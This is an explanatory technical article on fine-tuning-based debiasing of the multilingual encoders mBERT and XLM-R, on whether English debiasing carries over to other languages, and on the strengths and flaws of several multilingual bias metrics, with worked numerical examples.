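# Debiasing mBERT and XLM-R by fine-tuning: whether it carries over between languages

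## The two models, the bias in them and how fine-tuning tries to remove it

mBERT and XLM-R are multilingual encoders: models that turn text in many languages into vectors (lists of numbers) that other software can work with. Google released mBERT, short for multilingual BERT, in November 2018, and Facebook AI followed with XLM-R a year later. Both are small and old by the standards of 2026, but people still use them. Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, a download page for one version of mBERT, shows more than four million downloads in a month. Developers typically take such a model, train it a little further on a task like sorting comments or finding names in a text, and end up with a tool that works in dozens of languages.

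Stereotypes that the original model learned from its training text can remain after fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to remove them through further training, which they call debiasing. Most of the word lists and test sets for debiasing are in English, so researchers hope that a model debiased in English will also be less biased in German, Hindi or Korean.

### Predicting hidden words in a hundred languages

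The training method behind both models comes from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to English. In the paper's example, the training program hides "hairy" in the sentence "my dog is hairy". The model outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make "hairy" slightly more probable next time. The program picks 15% of the word pieces in a text. It blanks out 80% of those, replaces 10% with random words (giving, say, "my dog is apple") and leaves 10% unchanged, because the ordinary text that the model will process later has no blanks. Nobody has to label the text, because the original words serve as the correct answers.

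BERT also trained on next-sentence prediction, in which the model receives two passages and predicts whether the second continues the first or is a random passage from elsewhere.

A model built for one language needs few changes to cover a hundred. mBERT has the same design as the English model, with one set of weights and one shared vocabulary of word pieces, and Google trained it on Wikipedia text in all its languages together. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, built XLM-R in much the same way. Neither model was trained on translations or dictionaries, and neither receives a tag for the language of its input. Both training procedures sample languages with little text more often than their share of the data, so that English does not dominate.

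Both models use the same weights for every language, so training on English text can change how they process German text. Conneau and colleagues measured this on XNLI, a test in 15 languages where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After fine-tuning on English examples only, mBERT scored 82.1% in English, 71.1% in German and 50.4% in Swahili. XLM-R Base, the smaller of the two XLM-R models, scored 85.8%, 78.7% and 66.5% in the same languages. Skill at a task therefore carries over, but less well to languages with little training text. These scores don't measure whether the removal of a stereotype carries over in the same way.

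| | mBERT | XLM-R Base | XLM-R (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Wikipedia | Filtered web text | Filtered web text |
| Languages | 104 (cased version) or 102 (uncased) | 100 | 100 |
| Shared vocabulary | 110,000 word pieces | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Length of each vector | 768 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Parameters | 172 million | 270 million | 550 million |
| Training objective | Hidden words and next sentence | Hidden words only | Hidden words only |

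The sizes in the table are those of Conneau and colleagues, who list the models side by side. Other figures for mBERT are in circulation. Google's own release notes, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), give it 110 million parameters, and the blog post *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019) counts exactly 119,547 word pieces in the 104-language version. A rough formula from Conneau and colleagues helps to sort this out:

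parameters ≈ 4LH² + 2LHF + VH

L is the number of layers, H the length of each vector, F the inner width of a layer (3,072 in mBERT) and V the size of the vocabulary. For mBERT, the first two terms, which cover the layers, come to about 85 million. The vocabulary term adds 84 million, or 92 million with the blog's count, and the total is close to 172 million. With English BERT's 30,000-piece vocabulary, the same formula gives 108 million, so the figure of 110 million looks like the English model's size applied to the multilingual one.

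The formula also shows that mBERT and XLM-R Base have layers of identical size. Nearly all of the extra 100 million parameters in XLM-R Base are in its longer vocabulary table, so only the large version of XLM-R can fairly be called "bigger" when explaining a difference in debiasing.

XLM-R's web text is also closer to Wikipedia than it sounds. It comes from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and was filtered with a method from *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) that selects documents by how close their language is to Wikipedia's. The biggest change was in the amount of text. Conneau and colleagues had over two terabytes, and for languages with few resources they had roughly a hundred times as much as Wikipedia offers. The text was still spread very unevenly across languages, with 301 gibibytes of English, 20 of Hindi and 0.8 of Punjabi.

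mBERT itself comes in two versions. The uncased one converts all text to lower case and strips the accents; the cased one, which Google released three weeks later and recommends, keeps both and adds Thai and Mongolian. Debiasing research has used both. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, worked with the uncased version, while Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, chose the cased one. Two results "for mBERT" may therefore concern two different sets of weights.

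### One sentence, two sets of enemies

The hidden-word exercise can also reveal a stereotype when the sentence contains no clue to the missing word. Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, used "A person from ___ is an enemy". In English the top countries were America (0.09), Iraq (0.08) and Syria (0.07). In Korean they were Japan (0.31), Israel (0.13) and Vietnam (0.11). The scores allow for how probable each country name would be anyway, so a country does not rank high merely because texts mention it often. Ahn and Oh connect Japan's rank in Korean with its occupation of Korea, and Iraq's rank in English with Western hostility towards it.

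Those answers come from two single-language BERT models, one English and one Korean. mBERT also gives stereotyped answers. Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (uncased)* lists mBERT's completions for "The man worked as a ___", which begin with teacher, lawyer and farmer. For "The Black woman worked as a ___", the list runs nurse, teacher, lawyer, slave. This is only a demonstration, because the two sentences differ in both race and gender and we can't tell which difference changed the answers, whereas proper tests use many matched sentences.

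### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the model's existing weights, usually on a labelled task. For debiasing, it is usually more of the hidden-word exercise used in pretraining, on altered text or under altered conditions, so Reusens and colleagues call it an additional pretraining step.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) alters the text. Vashishtha and colleagues explain it with a sentence about a doctor, which goes through the procedure as follows:

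1. A program searches a body of text for words from a list of gendered pairs, such as he/she and actor/actress (Vashishtha and colleagues started from 193 pairs). It finds "The doctor went to his home".
2. It writes a copy with the gendered word swapped: "The doctor went to her home".
3. It puts both sentences into the new training text.
4. The hidden-word exercise resumes on that text.

Suppose the exercise now hides the gendered word. The model gets "The doctor went to ___ home" twice, once with "his" as the right answer and once with "her". Its average penalty over the two is

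−½ log p(his) − ½ log p(her)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word. To throw in some made-up numbers, a model that starts with 0.8 for "his" and 0.2 for "her" has a penalty of about 0.92. An even split brings that down to 0.69, which is the lowest it can go, so training pushes towards the even split. If the exercise hides "doctor" instead, the right answer is the same in the male sentence and the female one, and "his" stops being evidence for a doctor. One sentence changes next to nothing, of course. The method relies on thousands of such pairs, and on the effect spreading to sentences outside the training text.

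Swapping group terms is easiest for gender, if gender is treated as binary. With three religions or three racial groups, a careless swap can turn a sentence about Christians and Muslims into one about Jews and Jews. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, avoid this by swapping all the groups in a sentence at once, and they add two altered copies of each sentence instead of one.

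The other difficulty is grammar. Hindi verbs change with the gender of the person, so swapping a single word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Vashishtha and colleagues avoided this by swapping the words in English and then machine-translating the sentences, though the translation can introduce errors. These difficulties help explain why so many people would rather debias in English and hope the effect carries over to other languages.

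Dropout debiasing leaves the text unchanged. Ordinary BERT training switches off parts of the network at random, with a probability of 0.1 in every layer, to keep the model from depending too heavily on any one part. Dropout debiasing raises that probability and continues the hidden-word exercise. The doctor sentence keeps its "his", but a larger portion of the network is switched off, and a different one at each step. This is meant to weaken the link from "doctor" to "his" if it depends on only a few parts. The method needs no word list, so it is as easy to run in Dutch as in English. However, it doesn't target stereotypes, and it treats the link between "doctor" and "hospital" in the same way. Reusens and colleagues ran both CDA and dropout debiasing on a tenth of the Wikipedia in each language they studied.

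Adapters are a different kind of thing, since they determine which weights can move and say nothing about the text. An adapter is a small trainable module that sits inside a model whose other weights stay fixed, and researchers often combine it with CDA. Xie and Lukasiewicz place one in every layer, where it changes each vector h to

h + f(h · W_down) · W_up

In the gender experiments, W_down reduces the 768 numbers of h to 16, f is a simple non-linear function, and W_up expands the 16 back to 768. The model adds the result to the original vector as a correction. Training on the doctor sentences changes only the adapters. In English BERT, they have 304,320 trainable parameters, less than 0.3% of the 109.5 million that stay fixed. Removing the adapters restores the original model.

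Training such a small module can be enough to reduce measured bias, at least in English. Xie and Lukasiewicz measured gender bias with CrowS-Pairs, a test on which 50% is neutral. English BERT originally scored 57.25%. Adapters with CDA lowered this to 51.68%, while retraining all the weights on the same kind of text lowered it only to 56.11%, with a spread of about two points between runs. On a second test, StereoSet, the two approaches scored almost the same (56.04% and 56.43%), so the advantage of adapters may depend largely on the choice of test. Adapters and the other small modules in the study were less effective against bias on race and religion, which Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute to the limits of CDA.

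Projection methods, the main alternative to all this, skip the retraining and remove a "gender direction" from the model's vectors.

### Three meanings of cross-lingual bias

The main question is how much bias remains in one language after debiasing in another. The source language is the language of the debiasing text, and the target language is the one in which researchers measure the remaining bias. Cross-lingual transfer of debiasing occurs when debiasing in the source language reduces bias in the target language. Reusens and colleagues tested for this by debiasing mBERT in English, French, German or Dutch and then measuring the bias of each resulting model in all four languages. Debiasing is called zero-shot when the debiasing text contains nothing in the target language. Vashishtha and colleagues use the term for models that they fine-tuned on English sentence pairs and tested in languages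 such as Hindi and Tamil.

"Cross-lingual bias" can also mean that a model's bias differs between languages, with no debiasing involved. Ahn and Oh measured how far mBERT's country predictions diverge between pairs of languages, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69 (no overlap). The divergence was 0.130 between English and German and 0.366 between English and Korean. mBERT's biases evidently differ between languages even though it uses the same weights for all of them. This matters for whether debiasing carries over, because there is no obvious reason why English text that weakens a link between Iraq and "enemy" would affect a Korean link between Japan and "enemy".

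A third use of the phrase concerns classifiers that developers train in one language and run in another. In an English example, Ahn and Oh trained a BERT classifier to flag toxic comments, and it wrongly flagged 12.9% of the harmless comments that mentioned Afghanistan, compared with 3.0% of those that mentioned France. Toxic comments were also about three times as common among the training comments that named Afghanistan. If the same classifier were built on mBERT and run on German comments, it might show the same skew. Part of that skew would come from the labelled English comments, which debiasing the encoder beforehand does not change.

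## How bias is scored in more than one language

To show that English debiasing also worked in German, researchers need German bias scores from before and after the training. Experiments on mBERT and XLM-R have mostly used five scoring methods. All of them start from the probabilities that a model gives to words, but they compare different things, and some can't distinguish a neutral model from one that is now biased in the opposite direction from the stereotype.

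### Pairs of sentences that differ in one group

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences collected from crowdworkers in the United States. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the group they mention. For example, one pair consists of "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence about people who live in mansions. Five other workers checked each of the original 2,000 pairs, and about a quarter failed. Of the remaining pairs, 516 concern race, 262 gender and 105 religion, and the rest cover six other kinds of bias, such as age and nationality.

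A hidden-word model has no direct probability for a whole sentence, so the scoring program builds a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. It hides one word at a time, looks up the probability that the model gives to the right word, and adds up the logarithms:

score(S) = Σ log P(u | all other words of S)

The sum runs over the words u that both sentences share. The program never hides the words that differ, because a common name like John would otherwise score higher than a rare one like Shaniqua just for being more frequent. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher sum, and 50% means no overall preference.

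Nangia and colleagues illustrate this with "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". With invented probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

| Hidden word | Probability in John's sentence | Probability in Shaniqua's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ran | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| into | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| old | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| football | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| friend | 0.40 | 0.50 |
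| Sum of the logarithms | −7.24 | −7.93 |

If we take John's sentence as the more stereotyped one, this pair counts towards the bias score. "Football" favours John's sentence by more than "friend" favours the other. Sums of −7.24 and −7.25 would have counted the same, because the percentage depends only on which sentence has the higher sum.

Many debiasing papers reverse the original CrowS-Pairs method. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) hide the words that differ, so that the model's probability for "trailers" is compared directly with its probability for "mansions". They chose this because other researchers had found signs that pseudo-log-likelihoods are poorly calibrated. However, it lets word frequency affect the score, which Nangia and colleagues had designed the original method to avoid. Reusens and colleagues used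 the version from Meade and colleagues in their mBERT experiments, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from the original method.

Their headline figure is also a distance from neutrality, |score − 50|, averaged over gender, race and religion. This distance doesn't show the direction of the bias. A model that moves from 58% to 42% stays 8 points from neutral, although it has overcorrected and now prefers the opposite of the stereotype. Averaging the raw percentages can hide bias too, because scores above and below 50% cancel out. Before any debiasing, mBERT's English scores were 49.17% for gender, 44.17% for race and 60.00% for religion. Their average is 51.11%, which looks almost neutral.

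### Names, blanks and translated talks

DisCo, short for Discovery of Correlations, doesn't need a list of stereotypes. It began as an English test, and Vashishtha and colleagues extended it to Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. Multilingual DisCo works as follows:

1. A program takes one of 14 templates, such as "{PERSON} likes to {BLANK}", and inserts a man's or a woman's name.
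2. The model predicts words for the blank, and the program keeps the top predictions.
3. After many names, a chi-squared test checks whether a prediction comes up equally often for men and for women. A p-value below 0.05 marks the prediction as gendered.
4. The score is the fraction of filled blanks that contain gendered predictions, from 0 (no detectable bias) to 1.

The chi-squared statistic is Σ (O − E)²/E, where O is how often something happened and E is how often it would have happened if gender made no difference. Suppose a model predicts "cook" for about 30% of the women's names and 10% of the men's. With the 164 pairs of names that Vashishtha and colleagues had for Hindi, the statistic is about 21, far above the cutoff of 3.84. They had only 19 pairs for Tamil. Six women's names against two men's gives about 2.5, so nearly the same difference doesn't count as bias. It is therefore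 safer to compare Tamil before and after debiasing than to compare Tamil with Hindi. (Having few names doesn't guarantee a low score, though. XLM-R starts at 0.94 in Tamil.)

Hindi verbs are gendered, so the Hindi templates have a male and a female version, which native speakers corrected. The sentences are grammatical, but the blank now appears in two slightly different sentences, so some of the difference in predictions might come from the verb rather than from stereotypes.

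The Multilingual Bias Evaluation score (MBE) takes its sentences from existing translations. Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, used TED talks and news articles that exist in English and in another language. A program searches the English side for words like "she" or "father" and takes the matching sentences in the other language. This produces a set of male sentences and a set of female ones, with no need for gender word lists in eight languages. The program then computes a likelihood for each sentence T:

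A(T) = (1/|T|) Σ α log P(w | T)

Here |T| is the number of words, and this time the program hides none of them. The weight α is the average attention that the model pays to the word w, so that important words count for more. Finally, the program compares every male sentence m with every female sentence f:

MBE = 100 × Σ C(m, f) · [A(m) > A(f)] / Σ C(m, f)

The square bracket is 1 if the male sentence has the higher likelihood and 0 if it doesn't. C is the similarity of the two sentences, measured with the model's own vectors, so a comparison between two sentences about sport counts for more than one between a sentence about sport and one about cooking. A score above 50 means that the model favours male sentences. The text of Kaneko and colleagues' paper states the reverse at one point, but the formula is clear. Vashishtha and colleagues report |50 − MBE|, which, like the CrowS-Pairs distance,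 doesn't show the direction of the bias.

MBE measures a general preference for one gender, which isn't quite the same as a stereotype. A model that links men to medicine and women to nursing equally strongly could score 50. Still, across 11 models, Kaneko and colleagues found that MBE had a correlation of 0.63 with a similar score on the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs, which people wrote by hand. When they matched male and female sentences at random, the correlation was only 0.05.

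The choice of sentences strongly affects the score, however. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, noticed that the original study used only about a quarter of the suitable TED sentences. When they used all of them, the score of a German model fell from 54.69 to 45.78. Models for Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish also went from favouring men to favouring women. These are single-language models, but nothing about mBERT or XLM-R suggests that their scores would be unaffected.

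Yu and colleagues also checked whether translations keep the gender of the English sentence. They found a matching gender word in 92% of the German translations, 37% of the Japanese and 19% of the Arabic. Japanese speakers often leave out "he" and "she", so some of the "male" and "female" sentences in Japanese may not indicate gender.

### The size of a preference

Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, wanted a score that they could compare between models. Their Normalized Bias Score (NBS) uses the pseudo-log-likelihood from CrowS-Pairs, but measures how far apart the two sentences are:

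NBS = average of |score(S) − score(S′)| / W

S and S′ are the two sentences of a pair. W is the typical size of a sentence score for that model, which Zhou and Lu calculate by averaging |score(S) + score(S′)|/2 over the pairs in each language and then over all the languages. An NBS of 0 means the model gives both sentences of every pair the same score.

Here is a miniature version with invented scores for two languages and two pairs in each:

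| Pair | Stereotyped sentence | Other sentence | Gap | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | −18 | −22 | 4 | 20 |
| English 2 | −31 | −29 | 2 | 30 |
| Thai 1 | −40 | −46 | 6 | 43 |
| Thai 2 | −54 | −60 | 6 | 57 |

The average size is 25 in English and 50 in Thai, so W is 37.5. The average gap is 3 in English and 6 in Thai, so the NBS is 3/37.5 = 0.08 in English and 6/37.5 = 0.16 in Thai. The published scores appear to be this ratio times 100, which would make these 8 and 16.

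Thai looks twice as biased as English here only because the two languages share one W. The gap is 12% of the average size in both. Sentence scores grow when the text splits into more word pieces or when the model predicts the words badly, so some of the difference between mBERT's NBS in English (46.76) and Thai (90.69) in Zhou and Lu's results may have nothing to do with stereotypes.

NBS also can't show overcorrection. Swapping the two scores in each Thai row, so that the model prefers the less stereotyped sentence both times, lowers the CrowS-Pairs percentage for Thai from 100% to 0% but leaves the NBS at 16.

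Or suppose that the Thai gaps shrink from 6 to 3 and the average sizes stay the same. The NBS halves, even though the model still gives the stereotype a higher probability in every pair. The stereotype may have weakened, or the model's predictions may have become less certain overall. In the extreme case, a useless model that gives all 250,000 entries in XLM-R's vocabulary the same probability at every blank has an NBS of exactly zero.

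The size of a preference is also worth knowing, and Nangia and colleagues looked at it too. They considered a model unbiased if it scored 50% and had only a small preference between the sentences in each pair. A score of 50% with large preferences could mean that the model has strong stereotypes in half the pairs and strong reversed ones in the other half.

### Thirty countries at once

Pairs don't work well for nationality, where there are many groups to compare. Ahn and Oh use a ratio for each country name:

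P′ = P(country | "A person from ___ is an enemy") / P(country | the same sentence with "enemy" hidden as well)

The Categorical Bias score is the variance of log P′ across 30 countries, averaged over ten templates and 70 descriptions of people, such as "professor" or "refugee". Suppose there are only three countries, and the word "enemy" makes Iraq four times as probable, does not change Japan's probability, and makes France a quarter as probable. The three logarithms are 1.39, 0 and −1.39, and their variance is 1.28. If Iraq and France trade places, the variance is still 1.28, so this score doesn't measure the direction of the bias either.

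The scale of the scores is a bigger problem. mBERT scores 0.66 in English and 392.89 in Korean. A variance of 0.66 corresponds to a typical factor of a little over two, which is plausible for a stereotype. A variance of 392.89 corresponds to a factor of about 400 million, and it's hard to believe that any stereotype is that strong. One possible cause is that when a country name splits into several word pieces, the program multiplies their probabilities, which can make small errors grow. Whatever the cause, these scores don't show that mBERT is 600 times as prejudiced in Korean as in English.

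| Measure | What it compares | Value without bias | Can it show overcorrection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | A stereotyped sentence and its counterpart | 50% | Yes, but the distance from 50% can't |
| Multilingual DisCo | Predictions after men's and women's names | 0 | No |
| MBE | Male and female sentences | 50 | Only for a general preference for one gender, and the distance from 50 can't |
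| NBS | The gap between the sentences of a pair | 0 | No |
| Categorical Bias | The effect of a description on 30 country names | 0 | No |

### What forty pairs can show

No full CrowS-Pairs existed in German or Dutch when Reusens and colleagues did their experiments, so they translated samples. They drew 40 pairs at a time with three random seeds (40 for each kind of bias, judging by the steps between the published scores). They settled on 40 because scores on samples of that size correlated at more than 75% with scores on the full set. That's a reasonable check, but a correlation doesn't give the margin of error. The usual formula for a percentage does:

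standard error = 100 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, and n is the number of pairs. Near 50%, the standard error is 7.9 points for 40 pairs, 4.6 for 120 and 1.3 for all 1,508. Chance can easily move a score by two standard errors, which is about 9 points with 120 pairs. The error is somewhat larger for religion, because CrowS-Pairs has only 105 religion pairs, so three samples of 40 must overlap.

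Reporting scores as distances from 50% makes this harder to notice. A model that chose between the sentences at random would rarely score exactly 50%. With 40 pairs, it would be 6.3 points away on average. Before debiasing, mBERT's average distance in English was 6.11 points, about what random choice would give, so this measure showed no clear bias for debiasing to remove.

Changes in a score are easier to measure than the score itself, as long as the same pairs serve before and after. Only the pairs on which the model changes sides then add noise:

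standard error of the change ≈ 100 × √(f/n)

where f is the share of pairs that change sides. If that is 15%, the standard error is 3.5 points with 120 pairs and 1.0 with the full set. A change of three or four points on 120 pairs could well be luck.

Scores for the same debiasing method can also vary with the random seed used in training, so Xie and Lukasiewicz trained each of their models five times. Adding more test pairs doesn't reduce this variation.

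### Trailer parks in translation

Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs cover only what people in the United States widely recognise as bias. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, makes the same point and adds that short, isolated sentences miss biases that only appear in longer text. Zhou and Lu used Google Translate to translate the 1,042 pairs on race, gender, nationality and religion into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai, and they warn that the result may not reflect life where those languages are spoken. One of the race pairs contrasts "African American voodoo women" with "White American voodoo women", and it isn't clear what we could learn about Indonesian stereotypes from a model's preference between the two in Indonesian. A model could also score close to 50% on such pairs and still have many local biases that the test doesn't cover.

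Some sentence pairs are unreliable even in English. One published example pairs "People from the Middle East smell strongly of perfumes" with "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume". A model may prefer the stereotyped sentence simply because "the Canada" is ungrammatical. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) points out that both sentences of a pair may be biased, in which case it isn't clear which one a model should prefer.

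Machine translation adds errors. Kaneko and colleagues had native speakers translate the 262 gender pairs into Japanese and compared the results with those from Google Translate. One Japanese model scored 55.73 on the human translation and 45.80 on the machine translation, so the direction of the bias flipped. Simple templates also did badly. Another model scored 52.67 on the human translation and 88.31 on sentences like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Swapping the English names for Japanese or Russian ones changed the scores by at most 2.3 points, but Reusens and colleagues found that names significantly affected predictions, so it remains unclear how much names matter.

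Some bias tests don't rely on translated stereotypes. Zhou and Lu mention a French extension of CrowS-Pairs and a Hindi dataset for detecting social bias. Multilingual DisCo uses Indian names and doesn't need a predefined list of stereotypes. Ahn and Oh's score doesn't need the disliked country to be specified, so it can pick up hostility to Japan in Korean. But both scores also count differences that may be harmless. For training, *Multiple-Debias* (2026) swaps group words in Wikipedia text originally written in English, Chinese, Japanese, German and Spanish. This preserves more of the cultural context than translating English text would, but it doesn't replace a test made of stereotypes that Japanese or German speakers recognise as their own.

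### When grammar gives the answer away

A bias test can fail in another language even when its sentences are translated perfectly. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) measured how strongly BERT models link men and women to 60 jobs, using sentences like "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work" and the same kind of ratio as Ahn and Oh. The score is positive if the job makes the person word (here, "mother") more probable, and negative if the job makes it less probable.

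The method worked in English. For jobs that mostly men do, the average score was −0.83 for female words such as "mother" and 0.16 for male words. For jobs that mostly women do, it was 0.50 for female words and −0.68 for male words.

In German, the female words scored about 2.1 and the male words about 1.4, whether the jobs were dominated by men, dominated by women or evenly split. This is because German job titles usually have a male and a female form. The German sentence has to be "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau, …", where both "die" and "-frau" show that the hidden word is female. The score therefore mostly measures grammar. Bartl and colleagues point out that English and German are closely related, so similarity between languages doesn't guarantee that a test will carry over.

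Yu and colleagues found that about a fifth of their German sentences had articles, adjectives or similar words that must agree with the gendered noun. They added rules that change these words together with the noun, so that replacing "Mann" with "Frau" also turns "ein" into "eine". This makes the sentences grammatical, but the two sentences in a pair then differ in several words, and they differ in more words in languages with more agreement. For the same reason, comparing raw scores between Hindi and English is doubtful.

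### Unbiased, or just confused?

A model may look fair in a language it barely understands. Zhou and Lu also tested Qwen 2.5, a newer model that they describe as lacking proper support for Thai. Its NBS was 26.40 in Chinese, which it handles well, and 12.96 in Thai. They attribute the low Thai score to poor comprehension and warn against reading it as a lack of bias.

If debiasing a model with further training on English damages its Thai, its Thai bias score may fall, which would look the same as successful transfer. Meade and colleagues found that better scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet in English often came with worse language modelling, which made it hard for them to tell whether the debiasing had worked.

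StereoSet has a safeguard against this. It offers three endings for a sentence like "Our housekeeper is ___": Mexican (the stereotype), American and computer. If a model picks "computer" as readily as the others, it no longer handles the language well, and its lack of preference between "Mexican" and "American" is little evidence that it is unbiased. None of the five scores above includes such a check, so researchers have to add one.

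### A convincing test of transfer

A good test would use sentences in the target language that native speakers wrote, or at least corrected, about stereotypes that exist where the language is spoken. It would score the same sentences before and after debiasing, with enough pairs to detect a change. If debiasing changes which sentence the model scores higher in 15% of the pairs, it takes about 240 pairs for a five-point change in the bias score to equal two standard errors. Several training runs with different seeds would show whether the change is repeatable.

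A test of debiasing would also need a control model, because any further training can change these scores, whether or not it targets bias. Ahn and Oh's Chinese score for mBERT fell from 208 to 22 after further training on ordinary text. For CDA, the obvious control is a model with the same amount of training on the same English text, without the swapped copies. For dropout debiasing, it is a model given the same training with dropout at its normal level.

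The results should include the raw score for each kind of bias in each language, so that readers can see overcorrection. They should also include the size of the preference and a test of how well the model still predicts ordinary text in the target language. One bias measure is probably not enough. In English, Meade and colleagues found that CDA slightly improved BERT's gender score on StereoSet, from 60.28% to 59.61%, but average bias on SEAT, which compares the model's vectors directly, rose from 0.62 to 0.72. If two very different measures both improve in German after English debiasing, and the control model's scores don't change, transfer is by far the most likely explanation.

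## First tests on mBERT: adapters trained in English and ethnic bias in six languages

Two studies from 2021 lowered mBERT's bias scores in several languages. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, trained adapters on English text with swapped gender words and found less gender bias in German and, less clearly, in some other languages. Ahn and Oh trained mBERT further on ordinary text, and its ethnic bias scores fell. That makes the German result harder to interpret, because Lauscher and colleagues didn't test whether training on ordinary text would also have lowered their scores.

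### From English text to German jobs

Lauscher and colleagues call their method ADELE (Adapter-based Debiasing of Language Models). *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for reducing bias, still includes it. On mBERT it went like this:

1. The researchers took a third of the text in English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a large collection of books.
2. A program added copies of the sentences with gendered words swapped, using 193 word pairs. The result was a training text of 105 million sentences.
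3. The researchers inserted one adapter into each of mBERT's 12 layers. Together the adapters have 884,736 weights, about half a percent of the model's total.
4. Hidden-word training changed only those weights. It went through the original sentences first and the swapped ones afterwards.
5. The researchers then tested the model in languages that had played no part in the debiasing, which makes this zero-shot debiasing.

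The order in step 4 could push the model past neutral. CDA aims for an even split between "his" and "her", but here the training ends on the swapped sentences, which reverse any stereotype in the original text.

Lauscher and colleagues tested mBERT's predictions in English and German. They used BEC-Pro, the job sentences from Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, arranged in 2,700 pairs like "He is a mechanic" and "She is a mechanic". They scored each person word as Bartl and colleagues did, by taking the logarithm of the factor by which the job title changes the word's probability. The bias of a pair is the male word's score minus the female word's.

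A bias of 0.7 means the job title doubles the probability of the male word relative to the female one, because e^0.7 is about 2. The published averages seem to ignore the direction of the bias, since otherwise the jobs the model associates with men and those it associates with women would largely cancel out.

| | English, before | English, after | German, before | German, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
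| Average bias | 0.81 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Pairs with a bias below 0.7 | 55% | 93% | 39% | 62% |
| Pairs with a bias below 0.1 | 8% | 23% | 8% | 11% |

Before debiasing, a job title typically shifted the balance between the two words by a factor of 2.2 in English and 3.0 in German. Debiasing reduced these factors to about 1.3 and 2.0. The average bias fell by 63% in English and 39% in German, which left German nearly as biased as English had been at the start.

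Some of the German bias probably comes from grammar, though. In Bartl and colleagues' German model, the forms of German job titles favoured female words by about 0.7. If they do the same in mBERT, they account for part of its German bias of 1.10, and training on 105 million English sentences could have reduced that part by making mBERT worse at German grammar.

### Science, art and thirteen layers

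For Spanish, Italian, Croatian, Russian and Turkish, the evidence comes only from mBERT's word vectors. Lauscher and colleagues used XWEAT, a translated version of the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks whether male words are closer to science words and female words closer to art words. For each gendered word t, the test computes

s(t) = average similarity to science words − average similarity to art words

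where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score is an effect size, which runs from about −2 to 2:

effect size = (mean s of male words − mean s of female words) / standard deviation of s over all the gendered words

Suppose s is 0.10 and 0.06 for two male words and −0.04 and 0.00 for two female words. The means differ by 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.054, so the effect size is 1.86, close to the maximum. If every s were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.86. A large effect size therefore means the two groups of words separate cleanly, but the gap between them may be tiny.

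To get a vector for a word like "man", the researchers gave mBERT the word on its own and averaged the vectors from its layers. They did this once with the 12 layers and once with those layers plus "layer 0", the table of word-piece vectors that the model starts from.

| Language | With layer 0, before | With layer 0, after | Without layer 0, before | Without layer 0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
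| English | 1.42 | 0.20 | 1.36 | −0.08 |
| German | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.62 | −0.05 |
| Spanish | −0.47 | −0.49 | −0.55 | −0.63 |
| Italian | 1.02 | −0.25 | −0.55 | −0.63 |
| Croatian | −0.57 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 1.49 | 1.24 | 0.62 | −0.05 |
| Turkish | −0.55 | −0.33 | −0.61 | −0.34 |

Outside English, the score moved closer to zero in 8 of 12 comparisons. Lauscher and colleagues call this "somewhat mixed, but overall encouraging", which is a bit generous. Only four of the 12 showed statistically significant bias to begin with (Russian twice, Italian and Croatian once each). All four improved, but Russian with layer 0 fell only from 1.49 to 1.24. Croatian with layer 0 went from a small bias in one direction to a slightly larger one in the other.

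The results also depend too much on the choice of layers. Before any debiasing, leaving out layer 0, one of 13, changes the Italian figure from 1.02 to −0.55 and the Croatian figure from −0.57 to 1.08. The Spanish and Italian figures without layer 0 are identical, which looks like a copying error. The German result is the most convincing of the six because both the vectors and the predictions improved, although the vectors weren't significantly biased before debiasing.

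### Why vectors and predictions can disagree

mBERT first turns a text into vectors, and then an output layer turns the vector at a blank into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. XWEAT uses the vectors and BEC-Pro uses the probabilities. A developer who builds a classifier on mBERT normally discards the output layer, so bias in the vectors is arguably the more important of the two. But a classifier works on whole sentences, and XWEAT's vectors come from single words with no context.

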